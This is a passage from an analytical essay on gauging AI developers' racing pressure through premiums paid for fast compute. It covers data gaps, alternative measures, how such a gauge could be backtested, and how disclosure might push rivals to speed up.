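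Totals from different reports are also hard to compare. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion, while Forlini reported plans to spend up to $567 billion. An analyst who took October's figure from Forlini and November's from EconoTimes could mistake a difference in what the two reports counted for a large increase in spending.

Suppliers' filings sometimes reveal financing tied to delivery dates. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's quarterly report describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing, though such a facility doesn't put a price on speed.

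Turbine makers regularly report their orders but usually don't name the buyers, and many of the orders come from utilities. Announced projects are a worse guide. In May 2026 Rabobank counted more than 130 gigawatts of proposed on-site power for US data centres, far more than the 75 gigawatts of binding orders that SemiAnalysis counted later in the year. Data centre leases become public more often than the terms that would show spending on speed, such as bonuses for early delivery.

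Even a developer's size is uncertain. In *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers. It puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Its main source for Anthropic is a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's data centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. If the two companies had the same rival component in dollars, dividing it by data centre capacity would give Anthropic a score 1.3 times as high as OpenAI's, while dividing it by cloud spending would make the score 2.4 times as high.

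### Developers the gauge would miss

Google designs its own AI chips and doesn't rent them, so outsiders have no price to record if it gives more of them to DeepMind, its AI lab. The computing power of the chips that Broadcom shipped for Google's designs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but Epoch AI can't fully separate DeepMind's frontier work from Google's ordinary business.

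The public rental market is a poor guide to how the largest developers get their chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They use much of it themselves or rent it out through private contracts. Anthropic probably gets about half its capacity from Amazon's Trainium chips, which an index of Nvidia rents doesn't cover.

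Private contracts hide prices even from other buyers. Two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity without either knowing it, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*.

Government subsidies can hide part of a premium. Suppose an earlier grid connection costs an extra $50 million, and a state pays $30 million of that to attract the project. The developer's accounts show a premium of $20 million, though the developer might have been willing to pay all $50 million. If the state instead moves the project to the front of the queue, the accounts show no premium.

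Chinese developers are difficult to compare with American ones. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so dividing spending by revenue could make an ordinary purchase look like a sign of racing pressure. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, published accounts for their stock market listings in January 2026, and Epoch AI has used these to separate research computing from other spending. But US export controls make any premium they pay harder to interpret, because a Chinese company that pays double for a restricted chip may be paying to get it at all rather than to get it sooner.

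### Other ways to measure the pressure

Total capital spending is easier to track than premiums. Axios reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion in 2026. Their capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Unlike a premium, this total includes Google's own chips, and equipment that a company got early by planning ahead. But the leading AI labs don't use most of the world's AI computing, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* explains. A cloud company that builds a data centre for banks adds as much to the total as one that builds for OpenAI.

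The share of its computing that a developer uses for research shows what it gives up to improve its next model, even if it owns all its chips. Epoch AI's figures, taken from press reports, put Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers, so research took about 60% of the total. In Gan's model, developers race by raising this share. In practice, the share can fall while research is speeding up, if the number of customers grows faster. Epoch AI also found that final training runs use only a small part of research computing. Some of the rest presumably goes to safety experiments.

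A related sign is how much researchers use AI to speed up their own work. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. This could mean that OpenAI is in more of a hurry or that the agents have become more useful.

Anyone can measure the time between releases, including those from Google and the Chinese developers, but a company can release small updates more often without developing anything faster. Capability scores indicate how close the contest is, which a premium paid for speed can't show. By Globaia's count, the record on an index of more than fifty tests has passed from one lab to another 12 times since March 2023. A month's lead should matter more when the labs are so evenly matched.

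The lag between a developer's internal and public models could reveal hidden progress. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, more powerful than its Astra model, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A premium paid for speed might show that OpenAI had bought computing early, but not that it had already built such a model with it. *Could Internal Model Transparency Tame the AI Race* proposes giving rivals' safety teams and outside investigators access to internal models, which would also let them measure the lag.

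A long lag, though, could mean that a developer is racing in secret, which Fudenberg and Koh found can make restraint harder to sustain, or that it is testing a model for longer before release. An analyst who treated every increase in the lag as a sign of racing would penalise developers for testing carefully.

### Does the gauge move first?

The gauge is useful as a warning only if it rises before developers cut testing time or safety spending. A researcher could test this by fixing the formula, the benchmark and the alarm level in advance, with the alarm set at, for example, a 25% rise in one developer's score. The researcher would then count how often an alarm came in the two quarters before that developer cut its testing time or its safety team's share of computing, and how often an alarm came without a cut.

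The test should use only figures that were public at the time. Suppose a company signs a deal in January, shortens its testing in April and discloses the deal in May. A chart drawn later would show the premium rising before the company shortened its testing, but in April nobody outside the company could have known about the rise.

Each developer also needs its own score. The race game run by Fernández Domingos and Han gave some evidence that players who fall behind are more likely to make unsafe choices, so an industry average could hide the developer most likely to cut corners on safety.

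Good data on safety work are even scarcer than data on premiums. Developers rarely publish how long they test each model or how much computing power their safety teams receive. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher could calculate the share that are for safety jobs. That would show whom the companies plan to hire, but not whether safety staff have enough time or computing power.

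There are also very few cases to test the gauge on. Five developers would provide only 40 quarterly scores in two years, and a turbine shortage or a surprising new model could change all five developers' scores at once. The three clearest public reports of weakened safety work, about missing computing power, departing staff and shorter tests, all concern OpenAI. The gauge's best data, Silicon Data's estimates of future chip rents, don't cover any of them, because the latest report is from April 2025 and Silicon Data began publishing the estimates a year later.

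With so few cases, even a useless gauge could look successful. Suppose a gauge raises an alarm at random in one quarter out of four. It has a 44% chance of raising at least one alarm in the two quarters before any given cut, and an 8% chance of doing so before all three. If researchers tried twelve unrelated versions like this one, there would be a 65% chance that at least one raised an alarm before every cut.

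Anthropic may be an example of a false alarm. Its purchases of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 could easily have raised its score, but in November it delayed a major training run to improve security and alignment.

### How companies and rivals might react

Companies could hide their premiums if they knew that regulators were watching. For example, a tenant with a 15-year, $7 billion lease, like the one on the Louisiana site, could pay an extra $100 million to open earlier and spread the payment over the whole lease. At 6% interest, this would add only about 2% to the yearly rent, which an outsider would struggle to notice. A developer could also split a large purchase into smaller ones, or have a supplier buy an early slot and charge for it later.

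Other companies might want to look as if they were racing. A developer could publicly overpay for speed to convince rivals that they can't catch up, or to impress investors.

Publishing the gauge could also make rivals speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can publish proof that its AI has a dangerous capability. The warning helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the lab may be ahead. The rival speeds up if it thinks a lead is likely enough to outweigh the danger. Advanced labs lose more when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

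Suppose 60% of labs that discover a danger are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it is at least 40% sure that the lab is advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 2 and any other lab loses 1. If a lab gains 1.4 from issuing a warning, Ding's equations imply that the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If a government raises the gain to 2.1 by rewarding labs for reporting, the rival speeds up after three-quarters of warnings. Labs also issue more warnings, so the rival speeds up more than twice as often overall.

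Ding's model concerns warnings about capabilities, but a gauge of speed premiums could have a similar effect if rivals took a high score as a sign of progress. Compulsory disclosure wouldn't solve the problem, because advanced labs could no longer stay silent. In this example, the rival would be 60% sure that any lab with a dangerous finding was ahead, and would speed up every time.

Real developers can react to much weaker evidence than a published score. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. An article in Lawfare argues more broadly that treating AI as a race rewards speed over caution. A widely reported race score would encourage that way of thinking.

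One way to limit the harm is to give each developer's score only to regulators and to publish an industry average several months later. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce how often public warnings make the rival speed up. But the average might come out too late for anyone else to act on it.

### Is it worth having as one warning among several?

Even an inaccurate gauge could help regulators decide where to look. Suppose one developer in ten is cutting its testing in a given quarter, and the gauge flags 60% of those developers and 30% of the others. If a developer is flagged, there is an 18% chance that it is cutting its testing. If a second, independent gauge with the same accuracy also flags it, the chance is 31%. That would be a good reason to ask for the developer's testing records, but not to stop its next training run. Real gauges would not be fully independent,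 so a second flag would usually add less than this. A surge in customers, for example, could raise both capital spending and the premium for early chips.

The case for including premiums for speed is that companies spend money on them, whereas they can talk about racing or safety without spending any. Premiums may also rise months before a new model exists, while release dates and capability scores are available only once it does.

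But a good gauge would need private records of delivery dates and refused offers. A regulator with the power to demand those records could instead ask each developer how long it tests its models and how much computing power its safety team gets. The premiums would then be worth collecting only if they rose well before safety work fell, and nobody has shown that they do. Without that power, the regulator would have to rely on public prices and a very uncertain benchmark. Until better data exist, publishing the premiums alongside the range of possible benchmarks would be more honest than combining them into a single score.
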